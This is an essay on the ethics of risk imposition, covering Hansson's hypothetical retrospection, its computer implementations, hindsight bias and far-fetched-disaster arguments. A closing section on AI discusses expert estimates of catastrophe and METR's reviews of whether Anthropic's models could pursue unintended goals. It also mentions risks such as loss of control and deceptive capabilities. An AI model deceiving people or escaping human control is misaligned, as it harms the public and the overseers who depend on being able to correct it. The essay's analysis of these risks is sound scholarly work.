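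The 2004 version would fail if an exposure could be acceptable even though it left somebody worse off. Suppose an ambulance rushing to a dying child has to speed past the cabin of a hermit who grows his own food, wants nothing from society and refuses all payment. He gains nothing from any system of risk-taking, but most people would let the ambulance pass. Hansson could insist that the hermit benefits from something, such as protection from invaders, but the ambulance would surely be justified even if he did not. Steigleder's view handles the case more easily because it counts protecting a more important right in an emergency as a separate reason for imposing a risk. If Hansson accepts that reason too, the reciprocal-benefit rule can still govern traffic, factories and other continuing sources of danger, but it is not the only way to override the right against risk.

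## How does hypothetical retrospection work?

When the reciprocal-benefit rule allows a company to run a chemical plant, the managers still have to decide how many safety valves to fit and how much to spend on alarms. Hansson (2007), in *Hypothetical Retrospection*, proposes a method for making such decisions. For each option, the managers imagine the different ways things could turn out and ask whether they could still defend their choice in each case. For professional risk managers, he shortens this to "make a decision that you can defend also if an accident happens."

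### After the accident

Suppose a safety valve costs 1 million euros and would remove a 1 in 10,000 probability of an explosion that kills ten people. If the managers value each life at 10 million euros, the valve's expected benefit is

0.0001 × 10 × 10,000,000 = 10,000 euros,

a hundredth of what it costs. They leave it out, and the plant explodes. The explosion doesn't refute their calculation, which included that possibility from the start. If they believed in the calculation, they could tell the bereaved families that the deaths were an unlucky result of a policy that does more good than harm.

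Hansson observes that companies very rarely say anything like this. Some admit they should have done more to prevent the accident, and others claim somebody else was responsible. Official investigators don't ask about expected utility either. Their instructions are to find out what happened, why, and how to avoid a similar event.

Companies have lawyers and customers to think about, so their public statements are weak evidence of what they believe. But Hansson's complaint is practical. He calls maximising expected utility unstable because people find it much less satisfactory once one of the accidents in their calculations has occurred. He wants a method that lets people stand by their decisions even when things have gone badly.

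### Why regret is the wrong test

People already use a simple version of the method when they warn a friend not to drink too much tonight because she will regret it tomorrow. The warning works because a hangover is predictable enough. When the results of a decision are uncertain, events could unfold in several ways, which Hansson calls branches, and we can imagine looking back from any of them. As a first approximation, he wants us to choose so that we won't conclude that we acted wrongly, whichever branch occurs.

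Hansson rejects regret as a guide to decisions, although hypothetical retrospection sounds like the rules for avoiding regret that philosophers and decision theorists had already proposed. Rawls, for example, held that a rational person acts so that he never needs to blame himself, however things turn out. Hansson objects that regret often depends on information that nobody had when the decision was made. Suppose you decline to invest your savings in a high-risk company, and six months later it has made all its shareholders rich. You may bitterly regret your caution and still recognise that you made the right decision, given what you knew. Trying to avoid this kind of regret would not help you choose, since you would also feel it if you invested and the company failed.

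Hypothetical retrospection therefore uses only the information available at the time of the decision. Hansson cites the philosopher Michael Weber's distinction between regretting how things turned out and regretting how one decided. A person has grounds to regret how she decided only if she had a reason to choose differently at the time.

In *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023) use the term "negative retrospection" for the judgement that the decision itself was flawed, to distinguish it from the feeling of regret. They retell an example of Hansson's that shows the difference. You can have an apple, or you can toss a coin and win a holiday in Hawaii if it lands heads. If you toss the coin and lose, you get nothing, but you can defend the decision because you had a good chance of something far better than an apple. If you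 take the apple, you have no such defence, although you may enjoy the apple and never think about the matter again.

Regret also depends on what people will care about later, and their values can change. Hansson asks us to judge by the moral values we hold while deliberating. A young engineer who expects to care less about pollution once she owns shares in a factory has no reason to start caring less now. But it's often sensible to plan for personal preferences we expect to acquire, such as a liking for quiet. Hansson admits that the line between a moral value and a preference is not always clear.

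### The alarm that never rang

In Hansson's main example, a factory owner installs an expensive fire alarm in a building he will use only temporarily. The alarm never goes off before the building goes out of use, so judged by what happened, he wasted his money. But he can still think he was right to install it, because at the time a fire was possible and the alarm could have saved lives.

Now suppose there is a fire. The owner may wish he had installed sprinklers, which would have been much more expensive but also highly effective. Again he can defend his decision, by pointing out that a fire was improbable and that the sprinklers would have used up money he needed for other investments. Whether or not there is a fire, he defends his decision by appealing to the other branch.

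One decision can be acceptable in every branch because the owner may appeal to the other branches when he justifies it. He only has to show that he prepared sensibly for the possibilities he faced, whereas if he had to justify the alarm solely by what happened in each branch, he would have to be right about whether a fire would occur. Hypothetical retrospection consists in making these justifications before he buys anything.

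### Finding the branch that is hardest to defend

The owner first lists his options, say, doing nothing, installing an alarm and installing sprinklers. He then has to compare them with one another. As Kolker and colleagues explain Hansson's view, someone who chooses A over B is choosing A-instead-of-B, so there is no point in asking whether an alarm is good in itself.

The owner cannot examine every branch that might follow each option, so Hansson tells him to look for the one in which that option would be hardest to defend. For doing nothing, this might be a fire at night that kills a caretaker who could have escaped if an alarm had woken him. For installing sprinklers, it might be a year without a fire in which the company could not afford to replace a dangerous machine in another building. This isn't always the branch with the worst outcome. A meteorite that destroyed the building and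 killed everyone in it would be worse than a fire, but no one would blame the owner for failing to prepare for it.

The search also limits how far ahead he must look. The effects of choosing one option over another usually become more uncertain further into the future, so distant branches seldom give him a strong reason to prefer either. Burying radioactive waste may be an exception, because some of the danger will predictably last for thousands of years. The people making that decision will die long before the danger ends, so Hansson suggests imagining an evaluator who shares their moral standards and is still there to look back.

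Next, the owner should describe the branches in the same respects and, where possible, at the same date. Hansson compares 10,000 euros to be paid in a month with a lottery ticket that has a 50 per cent chance of winning 30,000 euros in a year. If you look back after a month, you know what the money was worth to you but not whether the ticket won. The comparison is fair only after a year, when you would know the result of either choice. Likewise, the owner needs to know the cost and the danger to life for both the sprinklers and the alarm, rather than weighing the cost of one against the lives the other might save.

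When we look back on a decision from a later date, we consider everything that has happened since the decision, including who endangered whom and who gained from it, and not just how things stand on that date. Suppose a leak drives the neighbours of a chemical plant out of their homes for a month. Even if the company has compensated them all by Christmas, the managers must still be able to defend the month of evacuation. Hansson thinks that this attention to particular people leads naturally to the right against risk that he defends.

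The method also applies when nobody's interests conflict. *Reflecting on the Future*, a chapter of Hansson's *The Ethics of Risk* (2013), begins with such cases, as when someone risks only her own safety or a group shares a venture's risks and benefits equally.

### When no option is acceptable in every branch

Once the owner has found the hardest branches, he judges his options from each of them. He should choose an option that is acceptable in every branch. It need not be the best one, so if several are acceptable, he may choose any of them.

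Sometimes no option passes. Hansson thinks that after a serious accident it is rarely appropriate to say that nobody should have done anything differently. People almost always learn something from the accident, and the fact that it happened is a reason to ask whether they were justified in thinking it so improbable. But precautions strict enough to withstand that criticism might be too burdensome to defend in the much more probable branches without an accident. When they are, we can foresee that every option will be open to criticism in some branch.

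Hansson treats this as a kind of moral dilemma and recommends the option that comes closest to being acceptable throughout. To do this, we find the branch in which each option is least acceptable and choose the option for which that worst judgement is mildest. He also states the rule formally, while admitting that the formula is more exact than the judgements it describes. Let f(a, v) be the degree to which option a violates moral requirements when judged from viewpoint v, where a viewpoint is a date in some branch and 0 means no violation. We should then choose an option a such that, for every alternative a′,

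max f(a, v) ≤ max f(a′, v),

where each maximum is the highest value that the option receives from any viewpoint.

The following grades for the factory owner's options are invented. Higher numbers mean that the choice would be harder to defend.

| Option | If there is a fire | If there is no fire | Worst grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Alarm | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Sprinklers | 0 | 5 | 5 |

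Without an alarm, people might die in a fire because nobody warned them, an outcome that is scored 9. With an alarm, they would escape, but the building would burn down. If there were no fire, the owner would have spent some money on the alarm for nothing. If the owner installed sprinklers and there were a fire, no one could criticize the choice. If there were no fire, he would have to explain why he neglected other investments for a temporary building.

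No option has a 0 in both columns, so the owner must choose the one with the lowest worst grade, which is the alarm. The alarm isn't the easiest option to defend in either branch. He would have done nothing if he had considered only the most probable branch, and he would probably have bought sprinklers if he had followed maximin, which picks the option with the least bad worst outcome, since the worst outcome under each option involves a fire.

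The owner has to supply the grades from his own moral convictions, because hypothetical retrospection is only a framework for reasoning. Hansson compares it to one of the two main parts of Rawls's theory, the framework in which people choose from behind a veil of ignorance. The other part is a set of criteria, Rawls's principles of justice, and hypothetical retrospection has no equivalent. Rawls used his framework to derive general principles, whereas Hansson applies his directly to the decision at hand. Hansson's situations are also more realistic, since nobody will ever stand behind the veil, but a factory owner may really have to explain himself after a fire.

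### Probabilities as arguments

The table has no column for probabilities, but Hansson intends each grade to reflect what the owner knew about them when he made the decision. Doing nothing gets a 9 because a fire was a serious possibility. Suppose instead that the building was a concrete shed that held only wet sand for a weekend. If it caught fire, the owner could say that nobody would have expected it, and his grade might fall from 9 to 1. If the other grades stayed the same, he should then do nothing.

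Multiplying the grades by probabilities would therefore be a mistake, because it would count the probabilities twice. If the probability of a fire were 1 per cent, the weighted grade would be 0.01 × 9 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.09 for doing nothing and 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.01 for the alarm. The owner would leave the caretaker without an alarm because a fire was improbable, although he had already allowed for that improbability when he gave doing nothing a 9.

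The method treats probabilities as arguments. If a precaution is useful in only one branch, evidence about how likely that branch is counts for or against taking the precaution. The evidence does not have to be numerical. An owner can know that a fire is more likely in a paint store than in a sand shed even if nobody can say how much more likely.

Expected utility still has a role when a decision covers so many similar events that the overall result will be close to the expected one, as with the seat-belt law. If a government aims to reduce the number of deaths but leaves seat belts optional, it will later find that choice very hard to defend, given the extra deaths. The aim matters because opponents of such laws usually object that the state is protecting adults from themselves, and pointing to the number of deaths does not answer that objection.

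Unlike expected utility maximisation, Hansson's method doesn't require a probability for every possible event, and it doesn't always weight decisions by the probabilities that are available.

### Teaching the method to a computer

Two papers turn Hansson's method into a procedure that a computer can follow. In the 2023 version, for each branch, the program constructs an argument that the action leading to it was acceptable. The argument for a branch of action B can "attack" the argument for a branch of action A if A's branch violated a moral principle that B's branch did not, and A was more likely than B to violate that principle.

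Under the second question, bad luck does not make a decision indefensible. Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, imagine a company that can either make a beauty product or research a drug that has a 50 per cent chance of saving lives. If the research fails, it saves no more lives than the beauty product would have, but the choice is still defensible because it had the better chance of saving lives. A company that made the beauty product would have to admit that it had passed up that chance.

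The programs depart from Hansson when no action is free from attack. For each action, Kolker and colleagues' program then adds up the probabilities of the branches in which the action is acceptable, and it chooses the action with the highest total. They test it on an automated university library that has a record of which book everyone else borrowed for tomorrow's exam. Recommending the book to a student revising late would raise the student's probability of passing from 0.3 to 0.54, but would use the other students' data without their consent. If the program takes into account both the exam and a rule against misusing data, recommending the book is unacceptable in every branch because it always breaks the rule. Not recommending it is unacceptable only if the student fails, which has a probability of 0.7. Recommending the book therefore has a total of 0 and not recommending it has a total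 of 0.3, so the library does not recommend it.

This total measures how often an action would be unacceptable but not how unacceptable it would be. Suppose we apply the same rule to the table of fire precautions and count only a grade of 0 as acceptable. If the probability of a fire is 1 per cent, doing nothing is acceptable with a probability of 0.99, sprinklers with a probability of 0.01, and the alarm never, because it is open to slight criticism in either case. The rule therefore selects doing nothing. Under Hansson's rule, the 9 counts in full, so the owner buys the alarm. His rule suits the method better, because he designed the method for people who would have to explain themselves after an improbable disaster.

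The 2025 paper restates the same rule as choosing the action with the lowest probability of negative retrospection. Kolker and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure also simplifies retrospection by looking back only from the end of each branch. In the 2023 paper, they were still asking whether a program could ignore someone's unhappiness if she was compensated before the end. Hansson would say no, because he wants us to judge the process as well as the final state.

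### Uncertainty and moral leeway

Uncertainty about the facts can also change which options are permissible. A man wants to buy his wife a ticket to one of two plays for her birthday. If he knows which she would prefer, he will probably feel obliged to choose it. If he has only a vague idea, he may feel free to choose the one he would rather see himself. Hansson calls this "uncertainty transduction", because uncertainty about the facts becomes freedom in what we may do. He presents it as a general tendency and allows that uncertainty can sometimes have the opposite effect.

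The same thing can happen when a decision involves probabilities. Suppose an expert committee estimates that drug A has a 70 per cent probability of curing a patient and drug B 80 per cent, and that the drugs don't differ in any other way that matters. If the estimates are well-founded and apply to this patient, the doctor should probably prescribe B. If they are uncertain, she has more freedom to choose A.

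Hansson leaves his readers to work this out using hypothetical retrospection. Suppose the doctor prescribes A and the patient isn't cured. If the committee's estimates were reliable, she would have to admit that she knowingly gave the patient a worse chance. If they came from a few small studies of much younger patients, she could reply that the estimates gave her little reason to prefer B, and that she had, for example, more experience of judging the right dose of A.

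A doctor who maximised expected utility could not use this defence if each estimate were as likely to be too low as too high. Her best estimates would still be 70 and 80 per cent, so B would still have the higher expected utility. Hansson holds that even this symmetrical uncertainty weakens the argument for B. This matters most when the doctor has some other reason to choose A. If she has none, even an uncertain estimate seems a good enough reason to choose B.

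Medical researchers rely on a similar idea when they randomly assign patients to an experimental or an established treatment. On an influential view that Hansson cites, such trials are permissible because nobody yet knows which treatment is better. Researchers would have trouble defending random assignment if they knew.

People can't always claim this leeway, because they are sometimes responsible for their own ignorance. The husband could have asked his wife's sister which play she wanted to see. Likewise, if a company released a chemical without testing it and its neighbours fell ill, it could not excuse itself by saying that the danger had been uncertain. The neighbours would ask why it had not tested the chemical, and the company would have known before the release that they might ask this.

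## Does hypothetical retrospection add anything to ordinary moral reasoning?

A company about to release an untested chemical can already see that its neighbours may one day ask why nobody tested it. It doesn't seem to need to imagine looking back from an accident to see this. In hypothetical retrospection, the managers use only the information and moral values they have today, so they could reach the same conclusions by reasoning directly about their options. Hansson raises this objection himself.

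His reply is about psychology, not logic. He thinks that imagining hindsight makes moral reflection more serious and concrete, and so may lead people to different conclusions. He compares it to considering a decision from the point of view of the other people it affects. Managers who picture a particular accident also have to picture the people involved, whom a calculation can leave out. He adds that many severe accidents result from careless acts that look indefensible afterwards.

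This reply makes the method's value depend on how people actually think, and Hansson had no data from anyone who had used it. He also left open whether it would help people agree. He had some hope that it would, because disagreements after an accident are mostly about who should have prevented it rather than what that person should have done.

### What imagining a failure does to people's judgement

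The nearest evidence comes from experiments on similar tasks. In 1989 the psychologists Mitchell, Russo and Pennington asked people to explain events, and varied separately whether an event was past or future and whether it was certain or only possible. People gave more reasons when they took the event to be certain, but whether it was past or future made little difference. Managers will therefore probably think of more causes if they assume that the plant has exploded than if they ask whether it could, but they will probably think of about as many if they assume that it will explode.

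The psychologist Gary Klein recommends a planning exercise of this kind, the "premortem", in which a team assumes that its project has failed and lists the reasons. He has written that imagining an event as having already happened makes people 30 per cent better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. The 1989 experiments don't support a claim that strong, because they measured what explanations people gave, not whether they were correct. In 2010 Veinott, Klein and Wiggins had 178 people evaluate a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic, using several methods. The premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than listing its advantages and disadvantages did. This supports Hansson's claim that the exercise changes people's minds, but lower confidence is an improvement only if they were too confident before.

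Real hindsight distorts judgement. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who didn't know the result gave a British victory a probability of about 34 per cent on average, while those told that the British had won gave it about 57 per cent. In a further experiment, he asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and they still gave it too high a probability.

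In 1995, Kamin and Rachlinski found a similar effect on judgements of blame. They asked one group whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and 24 per cent said yes. They told another group that the city had not taken the precaution and that a flood had followed. Given the same evidence about the danger, 57 per cent of this group judged the city negligent. Warnings about hindsight made no significant difference.

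These people believed that the flood had happened, whereas a manager who imagines a flood knows that it has not happened. But imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll asked people to imagine either Carter or Ford winning, and they then thought the result they had imagined was more probable. This is awkward for Hansson, whose method requires people to picture an accident vividly and then judge the decision by what they knew beforehand. A sensible safeguard would be to write down the estimated probabilities first and change them only for a stated reason, such as a newly noticed cause.

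### A program without an imagination

If the method's contribution is concreteness, a computer program that follows the same steps should show what is left without it. Kolker and colleagues built such a program in 2023. It describes a situation by a set of statements that are either true or false. Each action leads to one or more branches, which are sequences of events that each change one statement with a given probability. To enter moral values, the user assigns utilities to some statements and can sort these into classes, so that anything in a higher class outweighs everything in a lower one. The user can also specify forbidden states, which no benefit can outweigh.

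In the choice between an apple and a coin toss for a holiday, the holiday goes in the higher class and the apple in the lower one. The program then classifies the toss as acceptable, whether or not it wins the holiday, and classifies taking the apple as unacceptable.

The main test case, the university library, has ten branches. If the library recommends the book, the student uses it with probability 0.6, and using it raises the probability of passing from 0.3 to 0.7. The other students discover what the library did with their data with probability 0.05. Kolker and colleagues ran the case with several sets of values. The table shows three of these sets and the resulting expected utilities.

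| Values entered | Recommend | Don't recommend | Program's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing +1 | 0.54 | 0.30 | Recommend |
| Passing +1, discovery −1 | 0.54 − 0.05 = 0.49 | 0.30 | Recommend |
| Passing +1, discovery −5 | 0.54 − 0.25 = 0.29 | 0.30 | Don't recommend |

Each time, the program chose the action with the higher expected utility. When utilities on a single scale are the only values, one action can defeat another only if its expected utility is at least as high. Every objection to the action with the highest expected utility can therefore be answered. Any other action has at least one branch that turns out worse than some branch of the best action, so it faces an objection that cannot be answered. Apart from ties, the program must therefore choose the same action as expected utility maximisation, although Hansson designed hypothetical retrospection as an alternative to that rule.

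So the redundancy objection is correct for a reasoner with one utilitarian theory and no imagination. Kolker and colleagues say their procedure differs from analysing the consequences directly because it lets a machine justify its choices in a form that resembles a real discussion. One side says that another action would have avoided this harm, and the other replies that that action was more likely to cause a different harm. This is useful to anyone who has to check the machine's decisions. The procedure can also change the choice itself when the user enters several conflicting theories.

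The programmers had to settle several things that Hansson leaves to judgement. He gives no steps for comparing branches, so they treated every action as acceptable until an argument from another action defeats it. They counted withholding the recommendation as an action, although philosophers dispute whether omissions are on a par with acts. Users who have no exact probabilities can enter words, which the program converts to numbers using a scale devised by the American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent, where "probable" means 75 per cent, give or take 12 points. Users also have to supply the branches, so the program does not search for the situation in which a choice would be hardest to defend, the step at which imagination would help a person most.

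The classes of utility create another problem. A higher class takes priority however small the probabilities are, so the program would still select the toss if the chance of winning the holiday were one in a million and the alternative were a free apple every day for life. Kolker and colleagues recognise that this is a much weaker case for gambling than the original one, and conclude that expected utility must play some part.

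### Does the method make people too cautious?

When no option is acceptable in every branch, Hansson chooses the one whose worst branch is least unacceptable. Suppose engineers find a small crack in a footbridge that children use to get to school. Closing the bridge would add half an hour to the children's walk each way for a year, which gets an unacceptability grade of 2 whatever happens. Keeping it open gets a 0 if the bridge holds and a 3 if it falls. Under this rule, the council should close the bridge because 2 is less than 3, even if the probability of a collapse is only 1 in 10,000.

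Hansson could reply that the grade of 3 must be wrong, because grades are supposed to reflect what the council knew about the probabilities. A council that had relied on a careful inspection could say so after a collapse, and its grade might then be only 1, which would keep the bridge open. This is a fair reply, but the decision then depends on whether the grade is 1 or 3, and the method does not specify how far a low probability should reduce it. The experiments on hindsight suggest that people will reduce it too little.

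The rule also requires people to evaluate a precaution in the branches where nothing goes wrong, so it does not favour precautions as such. A bias towards precautions is more likely to enter when people imagine the branches, because they can easily picture the parents of a child who died on the bridge but find it much harder to appreciate the burden of several hundred tedious walks in the rain. To use the method fairly, a council has to put as much effort into imagining the walks as into imagining the death.

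People who expect to face real critics have another reason for caution. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026), a theoretical paper, considers a physician who chooses a treatment based partly on documented tests and partly on clinical judgement that she cannot fully prove afterwards. Having more treatments available lets her adapt her choice to what she learns. But any treatment she rejects may later turn out to have been better, and she may then struggle to show why she rejected it. She therefore has to weigh the benefit of an extra option against the criticism it may bring.

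Hansson's imagined evaluator is fairer than the people who will judge this physician, because the evaluator knows everything she knew, including the impression she formed when she examined the patient. His short version for risk managers, which tells them to make a decision they can defend after an accident, is less safe because many will think of a judge or a journalist and choose whatever is easiest to document.

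### Far-fetched disasters

A search for the branch that is hardest to defend could go on for ever, because almost anything we do might start a quarrel that eventually leads to a war. If the probability of some disaster is known to be tiny, the person deciding can say so in her defence, but often nobody knows the probability. Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, discusses this problem in nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small structures. Critics warned of devices that could control people's minds and enthusiasts promised devices that could clear blocked arteries, but neither side could say how likely any of this was.

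Hansson uses the term "mere possibility argument" for reasoning of this form: A can lead to B, B would be terrible, so we should not do A. He thinks such arguments are sometimes reasonable. If a visitor to an arms factory puts a newly made pistol to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun, it is reasonable to stop him because the pistol might be loaded, even with no reason to think that it is. The argument is much less persuasive against research on tiny devices that carry drugs to the right organ. The devices could prove toxic after many years of use, but they might also cure diseases better than existing treatments do.

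Hansson proposes two tests to tell such cases apart. In the test of alternative effects, we check whether A could also have an opposite effect that is at least as plausible and important. The possible harms of the drug research don't rule it out, because its possible cures are at least as plausible and important. In the test of alternative causes, we check whether something just as bad is equally plausible without A. Critics of nanotechnology feared that it would widen the gap between people who had access to it and people who didn't. Any other useful new technology could do the same, including those that would receive the money instead, so this is no reason to oppose nanotechnology in particular. The second test also applies to possible benefits. Nanotechnology might make it cheap to remove salt from seawater, but until somebody can outline how, it is equally plausible that biotechnology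 would do so.

The warning about the pistol passes both tests. No possible benefit of pulling the trigger compares with the visitor's life, and putting the pistol down removes the danger. The warning that a quarrel might lead to war fails the second test, because any of the other options might lead to war as well. An option is therefore not ruled out merely because someone has thought of a far-fetched disaster that might follow from it.

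The tests have a weakness in cases where we know least. Hansson counts an opposite effect as "not less plausible" even when we cannot tell which effect is more plausible. A supporter of a technology can then cancel a feared harm by thinking of an equally speculative benefit. In one of his examples, a critic fears that armies will use insect-sized flying robots to attack people. A supporter answers that the robots could also gather intelligence and help prevent wars. The critic then brings up terrorists, and the supporter replies that the robots could find terrorists too. Hansson leaves this dispute unresolved and values the test mainly for making both sides examine their assumptions.

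Requiring the benefit to be at least as important as the harm gives some protection against the worst possibilities. For example, better batteries would not be a large enough benefit to cancel the possibility that self-replicating machines will replace the human race. Hansson also suggests taking a possibility more seriously if it involves something new, has no limits in space or time, or disturbs a complex system that is in balance. In later work he makes hypothetical retrospection the last of five steps, after these checks have removed the weaker arguments.

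### Acceptable by what standard?

Even with a sensible list of branches, people must decide whether a choice is acceptable in each one, and Hansson's method gives no guidance on how to do so. A critic can say that this is the moral question they started with. Kolker and colleagues (2025) unintentionally illustrate this well. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and may die before the next delivery. He can take some from his neighbour Carla without her permission, but she may then die before he can replace it.

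When the program gives Hal's life and Carla's equal priority, it has Hal take the insulin, with an unacceptability score of 0.109. Adding an absolute rule against stealing, ranked equally with their lives, raises the score to 0.237 without changing the decision. If the rule permits stealing with compensation, Hal leaves as much money as he can and the score is 0.147. If Hal's life has strict priority over Carla's, he takes the insulin, and if hers has strict priority over his, he stays at home. Both decisions score 0, so the method can rate opposite decisions as entirely acceptable, depending on the values entered. Kolker and colleagues leave the choice of values to the people who must approve a system, such as its owners, regulators or those it affects, who may well disagree.

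*Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty* (Van de Poel 2025) lists nine standards for judging risks, including a surplus of total benefits over total risks, informed consent, Hansson's own reciprocal-benefit rule, and the absence of domination. Suppose two managers imagine the same leak from the same plant. One relies on total benefits and can defend the decision, while the other requires consent and cannot. Both have applied hypothetical retrospection correctly, but it gives them no way to settle their disagreement.

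One response would be to combine the standards by arithmetic. A decision-maker states how much confidence she has in each moral theory, scores every option according to each theory, and chooses the option with the highest weighted average. Van de Poel illustrates this with a government that is considering a lockdown during a pandemic. It has a confidence of 0.3 in utilitarianism, 0.5 in a theory of social justice that protects the most vulnerable, and 0.2 in libertarianism. With his invented scores, a full lockdown gets

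0.3 × 20 + 0.5 × 50 + 0.2 × 0 = 31,

while a partial lockdown and no lockdown get 26 each. Van de Poel rejects the method, partly because the theories may have no common scale and partly because the result does not supply reasons that could justify the decision.

Hypothetical retrospection has an advantage here. A government that imagined explaining a lockdown to a bankrupt shopkeeper would notice that "31 is more than 26" doesn't explain the decision. It would have to say whom the lockdown protected and why their claims came first. Van de Poel favours a deliberative approach in which people look for the decision that best fits all their moral beliefs, and imagined hindsight could help them discover what those beliefs are. Used this way, the method doesn't need a complete moral theory at the start, but people must be willing to revise their views when a case conflicts with them.

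Hypothetical retrospection offers much less protection against people who are unwilling to give weight to others' interests. Hansson's evaluator looks back with the moral values of the person who made the decision. A factory owner who thinks his neighbours' health is their own concern can imagine a fatal leak in detail and still find nothing to criticise in his choice. His neighbours would want him to imagine answering to them. Looking back with his own values doesn't require him to do that, so the requirement has to come from their right not to be exposed to risk.

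## Have the people exposed to AI risk agreed to it?

A chemical plant endangers the people who live near it, but the companies that build the most capable AI systems may be endangering almost everyone, including people who have never heard of them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, one of these companies, lists the dangers as losing control of AI systems, their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. Whether the companies should have asked permission depends partly on how large these dangers are, since nobody expects a neighbour to ask before creating a risk as small as the fire risk from making toast.

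### How likely informed people think a disaster is

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and could then revise their answers. They gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10 per cent probability of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as before. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception and weapons design, the average estimate was 21.5 per cent. Five risks stayed above 10 per cent even when the experts assumed that people would take practical precautions.

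These figures are less alarming than they look, because a "catastrophe" could mean a million deaths or a loss of 100 billion dollars, and a single bad hurricane can cost that much. Saeri and colleagues also warn that the numbers summarise expert beliefs, not measured frequencies. For human extinction alone, they cite an earlier forecasting tournament that put the probability from AI at roughly 3 per cent this century.

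Some people inside the companies have sounded more worried. Amodei put the risk of catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent in 2023, and that May he and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter about the risk of extinction from AI. Benton (2026) writes in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that humanity may not survive the arrival of AI agents smarter than any human.

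Outside reviewers' judgements about current AI models may not apply to later ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals that nobody intended. The reviewers work for METR, which evaluates how dangerous AI systems are. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They relied on the company's own internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which the company shared much more, covers the danger that AI systems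 will speed up AI research. It also rates the catastrophic risk from the July models as low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If people are safe because the models' capabilities are limited, they will need some other protection from more capable models.

Sceptics doubt that AI poses much danger. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI escaping human control and found many bold claims with little support. They would rather regulators looked at how companies already use AI. But they collected their papers in September 2024, so the review misses everything since, and bad arguments for a danger do not show that the danger is small. A chemical company owes its plant's neighbours a justification as soon as there is credible evidence of a risk to them. An AI company can hardly deny that such evidence exists if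 its own leader has put the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more.

### The taxi and the drawbridge

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström argues that the companies are acting impermissibly. He asks readers to imagine sitting in a taxi with their two closest relatives. A bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship, and the driver asks whether to try to jump the gap. Any sane passenger would say no, because the jump would save only five minutes and has a 1 per cent probability of ending in a crash that kills everyone in the car.

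Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then about to release GPT-5. He sees three differences. Nobody has a reliable probability for an AI disaster, far more is at stake, and the driver asks his passengers, while Altman has asked almost none of the eight billion people he might endanger. Häggström thinks all three make Altman's duty of restraint greater than the driver's.

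I think the size of the stakes is his weakest argument, because the possible benefits are also far greater than saving five minutes. For a passenger with 40 years left to live, a 1 per cent chance of death means losing about 146 days of life on average, which is absurdly much to give up for arriving slightly earlier. But if she were seriously ill, she might well accept the same chance in return for a cure, and Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. GPT-5 alone offered no comparable benefit. OpenAI released it in August 2025 without a catastrophe, but that doesn't prove the decision was right, just as the bridge holding under the heavy transport didn't prove the engineer was right.

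The failure to ask people is harder to excuse. If the passengers refuse, the driver will presumably wait for the bridge to close. But even this driver, who asks the passengers, does not ask the people on the ship, though the taxi might land on them. Users of AI products are in some ways like the passengers, and everyone else is like the people on the ship.

### How small a risk needs no permission?

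Häggström would not object to a manoeuvre with a probability of 10⁻³⁰ of killing him, because crossing a street is far more dangerous. He would not mind GPT-5 having the same probability of ending civilisation either. At one in a million, however, the expected number of deaths is

8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000,

which he considers a great many for one product. He doesn't treat this as decisive, because decision theorists still dispute whether it makes sense to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses. Counting future people would make the total much larger. With 10¹⁶ of them, a conservative estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the same probability gives an expected loss of 10 billion lives. Häggström calls this an impractical detour when the people in danger include his readers and their families.

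The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of human extinction a person would accept in return for continued AI development. He set his own at 2 per cent, partly because AI might save humanity from other threats. Häggström doesn't state his, but says it is far below the current risk, which he believes is well into double digits. If he means the risk from the models companies had in mid-2026, his estimate is hard to reconcile with METR's reviews. It is more plausible as an estimate of the risk from the whole AI race, and people might reasonably agree to a particular model without agreeing to the race.

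Häggström also warns against applying the parameter to each release separately. If every new model had an independent 2 per cent chance of causing extinction, the probability of at least one such disaster after 35 releases would be

1 − 0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.51.

The marksman who could shoot either skier but not both faced the same difficulty. To keep the total risk from 50 releases at 2 per cent, each could carry a risk of only about 0.04 per cent, and somebody would have to divide the allowance among competing companies. The calculation overstates the problem if the releases share one danger. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that the usual way of training models has a flaw that would prove fatal at the first release. If we survived that release, later ones would add no further risk. But a more capable model can bring new dangers, so the total would probably still grow.

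In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei objects to treating the probability as fixed. He rejects the comparison of building AI to rolling "grim cosmic dice", because the danger depends on how carefully companies train and test their models and how societies govern them. This is surely right, so any estimate is partly a prediction of how companies and governments will behave. Most of the people in danger have no part in those decisions by companies and governments.

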